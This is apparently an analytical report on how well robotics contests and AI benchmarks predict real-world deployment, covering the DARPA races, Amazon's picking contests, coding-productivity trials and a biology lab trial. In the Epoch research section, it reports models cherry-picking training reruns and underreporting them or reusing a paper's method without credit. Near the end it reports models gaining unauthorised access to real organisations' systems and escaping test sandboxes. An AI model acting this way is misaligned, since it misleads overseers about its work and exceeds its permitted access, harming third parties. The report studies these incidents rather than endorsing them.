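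Much of what teams learn never reaches industry. Von Drigalski and colleagues write that knowledge often "dissipates" after a contest, as members leave and the rest struggle to publish. Their example is a 2018 assembly contest in Japan, in which only one of 16 teams completed the main product, a belt drive. The team needed 50 minutes and seven restarts, but finished in less than 20 minutes the next day. The researchers found only one team that had published an article about its system. Serra and colleagues write that most contests give teams little reason to reuse one another's work, so teams often solve the same problems separately.

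### Problems that were already ripe

Sponsors choose tasks deliberately. According to Hauser and colleagues, the XPRIZE Foundation looks for goals that are "audacious yet achievable". If organisers are good at spotting problems that engineers are about to solve, deployment will tend to follow their contests even if the contests do not help to cause it.

An invented example shows how large this bias could be. Suppose that engineers will solve and deploy 80% of "ripe" problems within 15 years, but only 10% of the others, and that contests make no difference. Sponsors hold contests on 40 problems, of which 30 are ripe. Another 40 problems have no contest, and only 10 of those are ripe. The results would be:

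| | Ripe problems deployed | Other problems deployed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 problems with a contest | 24 of 30 | 1 of 10 | 25 |
| 40 problems without one | 8 of 10 | 3 of 30 | 11 |

The problems with contests would reach deployment more than twice as often, purely because of how the sponsors chose them.

This explanation fits Amazon's contests better than DARPA's. Correll and colleagues thought that existing or near-future technology could do the picking. But Urmson recalled that the consensus among roboticists in 2003 was "too hard", and *Semantic Robot Vision Challenge* (2009) also reports that many people believed the technology was not up to the desert race. In a 2002 report, the National Research Council had told the Pentagon that its target for unmanned vehicles was unachievable. DARPA was responding to a goal set by Congress, not to a general view that the problem was nearly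 solved.

But the 2005 race proved the sceptics wrong and showed that the problem was closer to being solved than most experts had thought. DARPA may have judged this better than they did, or it may have been lucky.

### Robots without a famous contest

Some robots came into wide use without a prominent contest beforehand. Kiva's robots were carrying shelves in warehouses years before Amazon's first picking contest. A 2008 paper by Kiva's founders, cited by Hudson and colleagues, described how to coordinate hundreds of them. Here deployment led to the contest, which was about picking, the work that people still had to do alongside Kiva's robots.

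Kiva is an imperfect counterexample because one of its founders, Raffaello D'Andrea, had led Cornell University's robot football team, which won its RoboCup league four times. It is unclear how much of that experience went into Kiva, but coordinating small wheeled robots on a football pitch has obvious similarities to coordinating them in a warehouse.

A large market for robots can develop without a famous contest, as it did for robot vacuum cleaners. The American company iRobot launched the Roomba in 2002, before the first desert race. The Robot Report (2026) says companies have struggled to get robots into homes and describes vacuums as the exception. But vacuums do a much simpler job than driverless taxis.

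Mining trucks are a closer match to the driving races. R&D World reports that Komatsu's autonomous trucks have hauled over 10 billion tonnes and Caterpillar's about 9.3 billion. Komatsu started its first commercial fleet in Chile in 2008, months after the Urban Challenge, so it must have done most of the development before that race. Caterpillar's trucks are less independent of the races, because Velodyne lists them among the users of its lidar. A mine is a private site with few pedestrians, so Komatsu's success does not show that driverless city taxis would have arrived as soon without DARPA.

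### Contests with other outcomes

Comparing the driving and picking contests with three less obvious examples and the DARPA Robotics Challenge for humanoids gives a better idea of what usually happens.

RoboCup's organisers want a team of humanoid robots to beat the human World Cup champions by 2050, which is 24 years away. Football robots have no ordinary job where their performance can be measured. Von Drigalski and colleagues call robot football a toy problem, but it is linked through D'Andrea to one of the most successful warehouse robots.

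Team CERBERUS won DARPA's Subterranean Challenge in 2021 on a tiebreak, with 23 of 40 points. The Swiss company ANYbotics made the team's four-legged robots, and companies now use similar machines to inspect industrial sites. But Boston Dynamics put its own four-legged robot, Spot, on general sale in 2020, so the result of the final cannot have started the market for them.

The German team NimbRo won the Avatar XPRIZE in 2022. Its robot took about six minutes to complete a course that Hauser and colleagues think a person could have finished in one to two minutes. Teams raised more than $50 million during the contest, and the AI company Hugging Face bought the runner-up, Pollen Robotics, in 2025. The funding and the purchase are not evidence that anyone relies on an avatar robot for daily work, and some of the investors might have backed the same teams without the contest.

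Of these six contests, only the driving races and Amazon's picking contests have clearly been followed by large-scale paid use of the skills they tested. Anyone who looked only at those two would greatly overestimate how often contests lead to deployment. Even two in six may be too high a rate, because the count leaves out obscure contests.

However, some of the contests are still recent. The Robotics Challenge finals took place 11 years ago. In 2018, 11 years after the Urban Challenge, the public still could not hail a driverless car, and someone making this count then would have put the driving races among the disappointments.

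### Why a forecaster should care

The driving races probably helped driverless cars arrive sooner. Research had faded before the races, and Google's project drew both its leaders and its main sensor from them. The evidence that the picking contests had a similar effect is weak. None of these cases shows how many years a contest saved.

The size of the effect matters to anyone who uses the races to forecast another field. If the Urban Challenge and the hiring that followed shortened the wait for public driverless rides by five years, the wait would have been 18 years without them instead of 13. A forecaster who applied the 13-year figure to a field where no rich company hires the winners would then expect deployment too early.

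If sponsors choose problems that are already close to being solved, the announcement of a contest is itself evidence that deployment may be near, and a good score adds less evidence than it seems to. A bad score can also become outdated because it shows people what to work on. This happened between the 2004 and 2005 races, and it can happen when AI developers train towards a benchmark.

What people do after a contest is therefore useful evidence, along with the machines' scores. By October 2010, Google had hired race veterans, and its eight cars had driven more than 140,000 miles with only slight human help. This was public ten years before the taxi service opened, and it was better evidence than the 2007 results that somebody would pay for the remaining work.

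## Which features of a contest made its results informative or misleading?

Judges at the DARPA, Amazon and humanoid contests mostly measured what they set out to measure. Some scores predicted later work better than others, though, and many of the differences came from the rules. The table briefly assesses how well each contest predicted what similar robots later did in paid or operational work.

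| Contest | Ranking | Level | Timing | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA desert races, 2004–05 | Fair for the next race, poor for companies | Poor: 2004 result out of date in 19 months | No date | Poor: no city traffic |
| DARPA Urban Challenge, 2007 | Poor: Google had not entered | Good for 2007, poor for later cars | No date | Mixed: proof of safety, but not fleet-wide failures |
| Amazon picking contests, 2015–17 | Poor: Amazon built its own robots | Fair: showed which task was easier | No date | Good: crowded bins, need for touch |
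| DARPA Robotics Challenge, 2013–15 | Fair from trials to finals, poor for companies | Good: far from useful in a disaster | No date | Mixed: lost communications, but not radiation or narrow pipes |
| Humanoid races, 2025–26 | Poor so far | Misleading for factory work | No date | Poor: nothing to handle |
| Humanoid work events, 2025–26 | Too early: weak match with shipments | Unclear: few completion rates | No date | Promising: failed grasps, unfamiliar objects |

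The obstacle column probably overstates how well the contests predicted later problems, because any contest produces dozens of failures and some will resemble later problems by chance. The verdict on Amazon's contests is the most reliable, because Correll and colleagues published their list of differences between the contest and a warehouse nine years before Amazon's engineers published their stowing results.

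The evidence for each rule's effect also varies in strength. It is strong where several contests show the same effect and suggestive where other explanations remain plausible. For some rules, it comes from a single case.

### What the course left out

Leaving real-world conditions out of a contest mainly weakened forecasts of the obstacles engineers would face, and the evidence for this is strong. The Urban Challenge had no pedestrians, the Robotics Challenge had no radiation or narrow pipes, and the shelves in Amazon's contests had no elastic bands. Engineers later had to deal with all of these.

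Leaving something out of a contest can also mislead people about which problem is hard. Von Drigalski and colleagues write that the Amazon contest was mostly about recognising objects, because suction could pick up the vast majority of them. The shelf was also so easy to reach into that many of the 2015 teams, including the winner, didn't need motion planning, in which software works out a collision-free path before the arm moves. Amazon's stowing robot later did worst when it had to push other products aside, but someone who saw only the contest results could reasonably have concluded that warehouse robots needed better vision more than better hands.

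Omissions do less harm if the organisers describe them, because readers can then allow for them. Correll and colleagues, who included two of the organisers, wrote that the products were lightly packed, "far from what would be expected in a warehouse". They warned that this might have biased teams towards suction and simple grippers, and proposed denser packing for later contests.

### Familiar tasks and new ones

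Teams that know a task in advance can build a robot for that task and little else. Teams in the DARPA Robotics Challenge knew the type of door handle and valve and the model of vehicle. Atkeson and colleagues report that most robots therefore had only one plan for each task. They add that behaviours that worked perfectly in the lab failed or became erratic on a supposedly identical setup at a DARPA test site.

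In 2017, Amazon made half of the products new, which rewarded more general methods. The MIT-Princeton team, which won the stowing task that year, built a system that needed no retraining for new products, according to *Robotic Pick-and-Place of Novel Objects in Clutter with Multi-Affordance Grasping* (2017). Amazon made the test easier by giving the teams each product's weight, which made the system's recognition almost perfect, but a real warehouse may well have such data too.

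A contest for small robot cars in a model town provides the clearest comparison between familiar and unfamiliar conditions. *The AI Driving Olympics at NeurIPS 2018* (Zilly, Tani and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 110 people submitted some 2,000 programs, nearly all for following a lane. The organisers scored the programs in simulation, on a single map, then ran the best five on real cars, five times each. In 24 of those 25 runs, the car covered at most three of the road's tiles. The program that won in simulation also won on the real cars, but 12 of its 18 tiles came from one run.

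The simulation also underrated a program the organisers already had. The program had been following lanes reliably on real cars since 2016 but did poorly in simulation.

A score earned under known conditions is therefore a poor guide to how well a robot will perform elsewhere. The evidence is strong, since the cooperative contest in Nancy in 2024 showed the same effect with household robots. Each team chose a kitchen it felt confident in, and then had to work in kitchens that referees picked at random. Serra and colleagues report that the robots had trouble with drawers and dishwashers even in the chosen kitchens, and more trouble in the others. Success rates also fell when objects were unknown, partly hidden or surrounded by clutter.

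### Human help

The 2007 driving race and the 2015 humanoid finals had opposite rules on human help, and both rules made the results harder to apply to real work. The race rewarded cars for recovering without human help, whereas Waymo's cars can request it.

The humanoid finals scored each robot and its operators together. *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) compared the teams' control methods with their results. Teams tended to do better if they balanced the abilities of the operator and the robot, and if they combined data from several sensors.

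A high score under these rules was a poor guide to how well a robot could work alone. IHMC came second in 2015 but did little work on software for autonomous behaviour until about 2016, according to *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026). Its current robot, Alex, can go through doors and sort objects automatically in tens of seconds.

DARPA deliberately interrupted communications to reveal how much the robots depended on people, but an unplanned interruption revealed more. As Atkeson and colleagues understood it, Tartan Rescue's robot, CHIMP, lost its connection while driving, during a period scheduled to have full communications. The robot crashed the vehicle, although its programmers could easily have made it stop by itself when it lost contact.

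Human help during a contest mainly affects forecasts of how well robots will perform. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because no organiser ran the same robots with and without help. Organisers could publish the number and type of interventions next to each score. When they deduct points for remote control, as at the 2026 humanoid games, the total doesn't show how much help a robot had. Banning help would not solve the problem, because many working robots will continue to receive it.

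### A fixed standard or only a ranking

A medal shows which robot did best on the day, but not whether it performed well. The desert races had a fixed distance and a ten-hour limit, so the rise from no vehicles meeting that standard in 2004 to four in 2005 showed progress. In the Robotics Challenge, comparing the winning robot's time with a person's on the same course made it obvious how far the robot was from being useful. There is strong evidence that fixed standards help people judge how capable a robot is, although this partly follows from logic.

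A test has to be hard enough to separate the robots. Yang (2026) points out in *NVIDIA shares how to evaluate general-purpose robot policies for real-world deployment* that when every system succeeds more than 90% of the time on the same test, the scores no longer show which is better. A passing result can also hide mistakes. In one of NVIDIA's simulated tests, a robot that had to put plastic bottles in a bin also put in an orange and still passed.

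Organisers can make a standard much more useful by having a person do the same task in the same place. Amazon's contests lacked this comparison, which is probably why so many accounts relied on an unsourced figure for human pickers.

### The number and variety of trials

Contests with few trials give unreliable rankings, and those with little variety also give a poor estimate of how capable the robots are. At Amazon's 2015 contest, each team drew one of five shelf arrangements. The organisers had designed these to be equally difficult, but for some robots they were not. Robots picked a bottle of glue more often than any other product, partly because it stood alone in its bin in four of the five arrangements. But in the arrangement that Team A.R. drew, the bottle was in a lower corner, and reaching for it tangled the robot's vacuum hose.

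Counting only a team's best run also hides failures. In NimbRo's second run at the 2015 humanoid finals, the operators triggered the wrong motion, and the robot later got caught on debris. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) reports that the crew had never practised this situation and lost a lot of time, and that the robot's motors overheated. The official table shows neither these problems nor WPI-CMU's consistency over the two days.

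The evidence on the number of trials is strong, because simple probability predicts the same problem. The evidence on variety is suggestive.

### Speed, damage and cost

Amazon's contest penalised damage only lightly, which favoured suction, a method its engineers later avoided for stowing. The scoring was therefore a misleading guide to which methods would work in a warehouse, and it hid damage as an obstacle. This is a single case, but the explanation is convincing because the engineers gave damage as a reason for avoiding suction.

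The organisers didn't require human speed in 2015 because Correll and colleagues worried that an early emphasis on speed would lead teams to fine-tune existing methods instead of inventing new ones. That was sensible for a research contest, but the results left out much of what a warehouse manager needs to know. The DARPA and Amazon contests didn't score cost either.

Adding speed to the score can make the results misleading if the organisers define speed badly. In the model-town contest, the formula at first counted the car's speed but not its progress along the road, so a program earned a high score for distance by making its simulated car spin in circles as fast as it could.

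### Whether later contests grew harder

A contest that repeats the same task shows how fast robots are improving at it, which is the closest a contest comes to predicting when they will be ready for real-world use. The two desert races were similar enough to reveal rapid progress, and so were the humanoid sprints of 2025 and 2026. Amazon made its contest more realistic each year, which gave better evidence of how capable the robots were and what obstacles remained. But because the contest changed, nobody can calculate a rate of progress from its scores.

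An organiser could keep one old task each year and add harder ones, but the measured rate of improvement would apply only to the old task. Driverless cars improved greatly between 2004 and 2005 but did not carry the public until 2020. The evidence that repeated tasks help to predict timing is therefore at most suggestive.

### Four recent designs

Some organisers have tried to fix these problems. Memmesheimer and colleagues, who published their results in September 2026, tested three robots under controlled conditions and then in the public places where they were meant to work.

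One robot swept an underpass at the main station in Ulm, Germany. In a closed-off area, it removed all ten coffee spills and nine of ten pieces of paper. In the later test, it cleaned up paper and broken glass but spread the coffee around. It cleaned about 14 square metres a minute in both tests, so measuring its speed alone would not have revealed the problem.

Another robot collected litter in Munich. It picked up all 15 items that the testers had scattered on gravel, where nobody disturbed it. On a public lawn it found only 16 of 23, mostly because it steered around people and missed the litter near them. The robot's log for the lawn listed 219 items, including litter that was already there and things like rotten leaves that the software had mistaken for cigarette butts. The log alone would have made the robot look far more successful than the testers' count did.

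The testers also drove the litter robot into force sensors. When a person controlled it remotely, it went faster than in autonomous mode and hit harder than the safety limit allowed.

These trials were still staged, and the testers scattered the litter themselves. Each trial lasted a day, with one or two scored runs per robot. The third robot, which recommended books in a library, scored 36% in the lab and 43% in a real library, but each figure comes from a single conversation. The team did not repeat the safety tests in public, and long-term trials were outside the project's scope.

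The contest in Nancy tested whether a component built for one robot would work in another. Teams offered 90 components, including software, data and hardware. They readily shared maps, object models, and software for vision and speech, but rarely reused the low-level software that controls a particular machine. This difficulty is useful evidence about real obstacles, because a company that wants to combine existing parts would face it too.

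Other parts of the event were less informative. Industrial teams had seen the test board beforehand, and referees suspected that some had tailored their robots to it. Household and outdoor teams had three attempts at each task, and only the best counted. Serra and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring may sometimes have favoured remote control over autonomy, and suggest scoring the two separately.

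ATEC2025, a contest at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, had robots sort waste, water plants, navigate open ground and cross a swaying bridge outdoors. According to TechNode, 392 teams entered the online qualifiers and 13 reached the two-day final. Its co-chair, Yunhui Liu, said some of the best teams needed 10 or 20 tries to succeed. If tries are independent, needing that many on average means a success rate of only 5% to 10%. Liu's goal is for robots to do 20–30% of basic human tasks with 90% success, so the number of tries is more informative than the winner's name. The robots faced real mud and stairs, but the organisers chose the tasks and no one depended on the robots to do them.

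The Chinese robot maker AgiBot held its World Challenge in Vienna in June 2026, with 526 teams from 27 countries. After an automated online stage, the finalists ran their software on AgiBot's own G2 robot, according to The Robot Report's *AGIBOT holds World Challenge 2026 to see how AI models perform* (2026). Because every team used the same type of robot, differences in hardware should have had little effect on the ranking, but the results are also weaker evidence of how the software would work on another company's robot.

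In the track for carrying out tasks, the top three teams scored 43.47, 35.66 and 33.19 points. The published account gives no maximum score, completion rate or number of interventions, so the scores rank the teams but don't measure how well the robots worked. AgiBot says its scoring emphasised reliability in long tasks, but it sells the robot, so it has an interest in presenting the contest as close to real deployment.

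### Does realism make comparison impossible?

The main objection to realistic contests is that nobody can repeat them exactly. Yang writes that real-world testing is expensive, slow and hard to reproduce, and recommends simulation for large-scale tests. NVIDIA makes a simulation platform, but the objection is still a good one. In the German trials, the testers could not control the weather, background noise, network quality or number of passers-by. If one litter robot meets a crowd and another works in an empty park, their scores don't show which is better.

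Organisers can answer this objection by reporting two results for each robot, one from a controlled test and one from a field trial. The controlled test allows a fair ranking, and the field trial shows what that ranking leaves out. The two results should stay separate because an average can hide important differences. Averaging the Ulm sweeper's results would have hidden the most useful finding, that it removed coffee in one test and spread it around in the other. Memmesheimer and colleagues similarly argue that a good score elsewhere should never make up for poor safety.

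Two tests cost more than one, and a short field trial will still miss rare problems. Using the controlled test to decide who reaches the field trial, as ATEC2025 and AgiBot did with their online stages, can also exclude robots that would do well in the field. In the model-town contest, a program that worked on real cars did badly in simulation, so a similar entry from a competitor might never have reached the final. Organisers could check for this by running the controlled test on a robot that already works in the field. If it scores badly, the test is probably eliminating good robots.

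## Do AI benchmark scores also part from real-world results?

A contest robot and the robot later put to work are usually different machines, built years apart. AI researchers can make a cleaner comparison because they can test the same model on a benchmark and in a real job within weeks. But their results go out of date faster because developers release new models every few months, and newer models have already overtaken those tested in several of the best studies.

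Benchmark scores have overstated AI models' real-world performance in software, research and laboratory biology. In mathematics and cybersecurity, the skills that models showed in tests have transferred better to real work.

### Programmers against the clock

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a change to the code, called a patch, and automatic tests check whether it works. In early 2025 the best models solved 40% to 52% of the problems, according to METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems. A software company could reasonably have expected such models to save its programmers time.

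*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study for METR, measured how AI affected developers' speed on real work. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, which was usually Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

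An earlier trial at Google found the opposite on a staged task. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 of the company's engineers the same complex assignment, and those with AI features finished about 21% faster. The two trials involved different tools and people, so staging may not explain the different results. But it could still matter, because a set task is new to everyone, while METR's developers already knew their code very well and may have had less to gain from help.

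METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools. The blogger Dubach gives its estimates, which the table compares with the earlier ones:

| Trial | Participants | Work | Time taken with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, summer 2024 | 96 engineers | one set task | 21% less | wide |
| METR, February to June 2025 | 16 developers | their own projects | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |
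| METR, from August 2025 | developers from the first trial | their own projects | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR, from August 2025 | new developers | their own projects | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR (2026) calls the newer data unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. METR thinks this probably makes the estimated speed-up too low. The developers who stayed away were probably those who gained most from AI, just as the strongest firms often stayed out of robotics contests.

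The 2025 slowdown was probably real for those developers and those tools, but it no longer fairly describes AI programming. Better evidence is hard to get. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. These estimates are suspect, because the developers in the first trial were wrong about whether AI was helping them at all. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

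Counting code has a different weakness, because the value of a line can change. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concludes that AI coding tools had at least doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The conclusion assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and others at METR disagree with it.

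A pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided the problem of refusals by giving everybody AI. It randomly assigned each participant Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot is a clean comparison of the two models, but because it again used a set task, it doesn't show how much either would add to a programmer's ordinary week.

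### Would maintainers accept the code?

METR also tested the benchmark's grading. A real project accepts a patch only if a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, approves it. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches written by five AI models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written the patches.

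Maintainers do not judge patches consistently, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which would raise a rate of 34% to 50%.

Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Roughly half of the patches that passed the automatic tests would not have been accepted into the project. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the program or did not solve the problem.

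The models were at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a patch after criticism. But METR also made acceptance easier by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally require. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, and does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

The study also found that acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores. If that is right, anyone extrapolating from the benchmark scores would expect useful AI programmers too early. But the evidence is weak. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

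Newer models have overtaken all five. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, close to the point where mistakes in the test itself limit the score. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the benchmark as a reliable proxy for coding ability, and writes that most people he meets at leading AI companies now program entirely through AI systems. His point is fair as to direction, since scores rose and professional programmers did change how they work. But METR's results show that the scores were a poor guide to how much of the code was ready to use.

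Near-perfect scores also leave the benchmark little room to measure improvement in the next model. More broadly, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

### Research without an answer key

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, have beaten human experts at some research jobs that a program can score, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. Much research has no such score. A researcher has to choose a hypothesis, decide what evidence would settle it, and notice when an approach has failed.

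Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this using the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who had spent months on the same questions then marked the results as they would a conference submission, giving one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

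The agents did all of the engineering without help but showed poor judgement. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. As instructed, they sent drafts to AI reviewers, who never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The reviewers raised many of the problems that the human researchers later raised, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text.

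Two papers are a small sample, and the human markers knew that an AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. The team repeated one experiment with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures.

Blind review by strangers would remove the bias but has its own faults. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees, the results implied that a rerun of the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only those that get in, much as a robot maker can publish only its robot's best run.

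Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 the narrower problem of inventing a training method as good as one in a recent human paper, which neither model had seen (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each AI had 3,000 hours of specialised chip time and no internet access.

Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods at similar training times and left out gains that did not come from the method itself, the figure fell to 15%.

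Both models also made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and reporting the best one. The best of several such runs can look better than average by chance, just as the best of ten equal robots can. Fable 5 described the reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final report.

The training data of two newer models probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method from memory, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to build the method but stopped after several bad results. Neither model fully implemented the method, though both had probably been trained on it, which suggests that a lack of ideas was not the only problem.

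Epoch's standard was demanding because the human method was a published success. Many human researchers who set out to invent a training method would also fail, and their failures would seldom be published. The result shows that these models could not match a good paper on demand, but not how they compare with an ordinary researcher given the same chips and the same question.

The nearest thing in AI research to a deployment record is the set of figures OpenAI has published from its own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded in 79% of jobs checking on training runs but failed in 75%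 of complex coding jobs on the software that runs finished models.

These are a company's figures about its own product. They also depend on which tasks the staff choose to delegate, much as a taxi company's crash rate depends on where it sends its cars. The percentage will understate progress if researchers delegate harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstate it if they learn to delegate only what agents do well.

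### A research group tries to automate itself

Epoch has also tested six models on 11 tasks from its own office work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the output by the standard they apply to one another's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average.

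Epoch then tested newer models. None met the standard for an employee, although two of them led Epoch's index of benchmark results, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...* (2026).

The index was better at predicting how models ranked at office work than how well they did it. In October GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index and was also one of the two leaders at office work. The other leader, Fable 5.1, was lower on the index, tied with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. An employer could have used the benchmark scores as a rough guide to choosing between models, but not to deciding whether to replace an employee.

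Eleven tasks at one small organisation may not represent office work in general, and a score of 65% is hard to interpret by itself. A graphic that meets two-thirds of the criteria might take five minutes to fix, or it might need to be redone from scratch.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

By mid-2025 the best language models outperformed experts on several written biology tests. Researchers worried that these models might help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work, but a written test cannot measure whether a beginner could act on the advice.

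*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a physical test of this question. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The developers' safety filters were off, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the results.

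The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

A second trial tested novices on written and computer-based biology problems instead. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, often to near or above expert level. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy with AI was about 3.4 times as high as without it. On one test with long written answers, AI made no clear difference.

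The contrast between the two trials is striking, but it does not prove that AI was useless in the laboratory. So few people finished the core tasks that the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Other measures favoured the people with AI:

| Laboratory result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core set of three tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
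| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant. People with AI also got further on average. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. Combining the evidence from all five tasks, the team estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

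The participants' accounts suggest why the help was limited. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any AI model, probably because a video can show how to do something by hand. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for routine procedures but often got details wrong when a task depended on exact choices. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

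The result applies to beginners using models from mid-2025. Much stronger models have come out since, and nobody has published a trial of this size with them.

### When a test reached real computers

In cybersecurity, by contrast, evidence from accidents suggests that tests have not exaggerated what models can do outside them. Developers test a model's hacking ability by having it try to break into a prepared system. Such exercises could have overstated that ability, just as a racecourse without pedestrians can overstate how well a car drives itself.

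On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The models lacked the safeguards included in the public versions. By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident, and METR had agreed to investigate independently.

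Other testers had similar experiences. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers in that case had deliberately given the model internet access.

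These cases show that the models also had this ability outside exercises. Nobody had arranged the targets to suit the models, so in that respect the incidents are better evidence than any contest.

The incidents don't provide a success rate. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found its first three incidents in six of them, TechSpot reported. That is about one run in 23,500, but in most runs the model probably had no connection to an outside system and so could not have entered one. The figure also doesn't account for how well the three organisations had protected themselves, and getting into a neglected system takes less skill than getting into a bank's. The incidents therefore show that models could break into some real systems, but not which systems would have resisted them.

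### Right once, or right every time

Part of the gap between scores and usefulness comes from how benchmarks count successes. A business usually needs the answer to be right every time, but most benchmarks report how often a model is right on a single try, and some count a question as solved if any of several tries succeeds.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) measured the difference between answering correctly once and doing so consistently. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try and, given several tries, solved every group at least once. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their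 average score fell to 85.8%, with individual scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Some of this fall is arithmetic, since small failure rates add up when every answer has to be right. But the fall shows that a score of 97% is weak evidence that a model can work unsupervised. The weakest of the 18 models had a gap of 80 percentage points between solving a group at least once and solving it consistently. Among the best models, the gap was as small as 7.6 points.

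The exact figures are not failure rates for everyday use, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. The selection used models from early 2026 and before, so it should have been less unfair to newer ones. The exam is also a benchmark itself, so it compares two ways of scoring rather than a score with performance on a real job.

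Questions about images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting a model reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. The result is therefore less worrying for a company that wants a model to read contracts than for one that wants it to inspect photographs of damaged cars.

### Why the gap differs between fields

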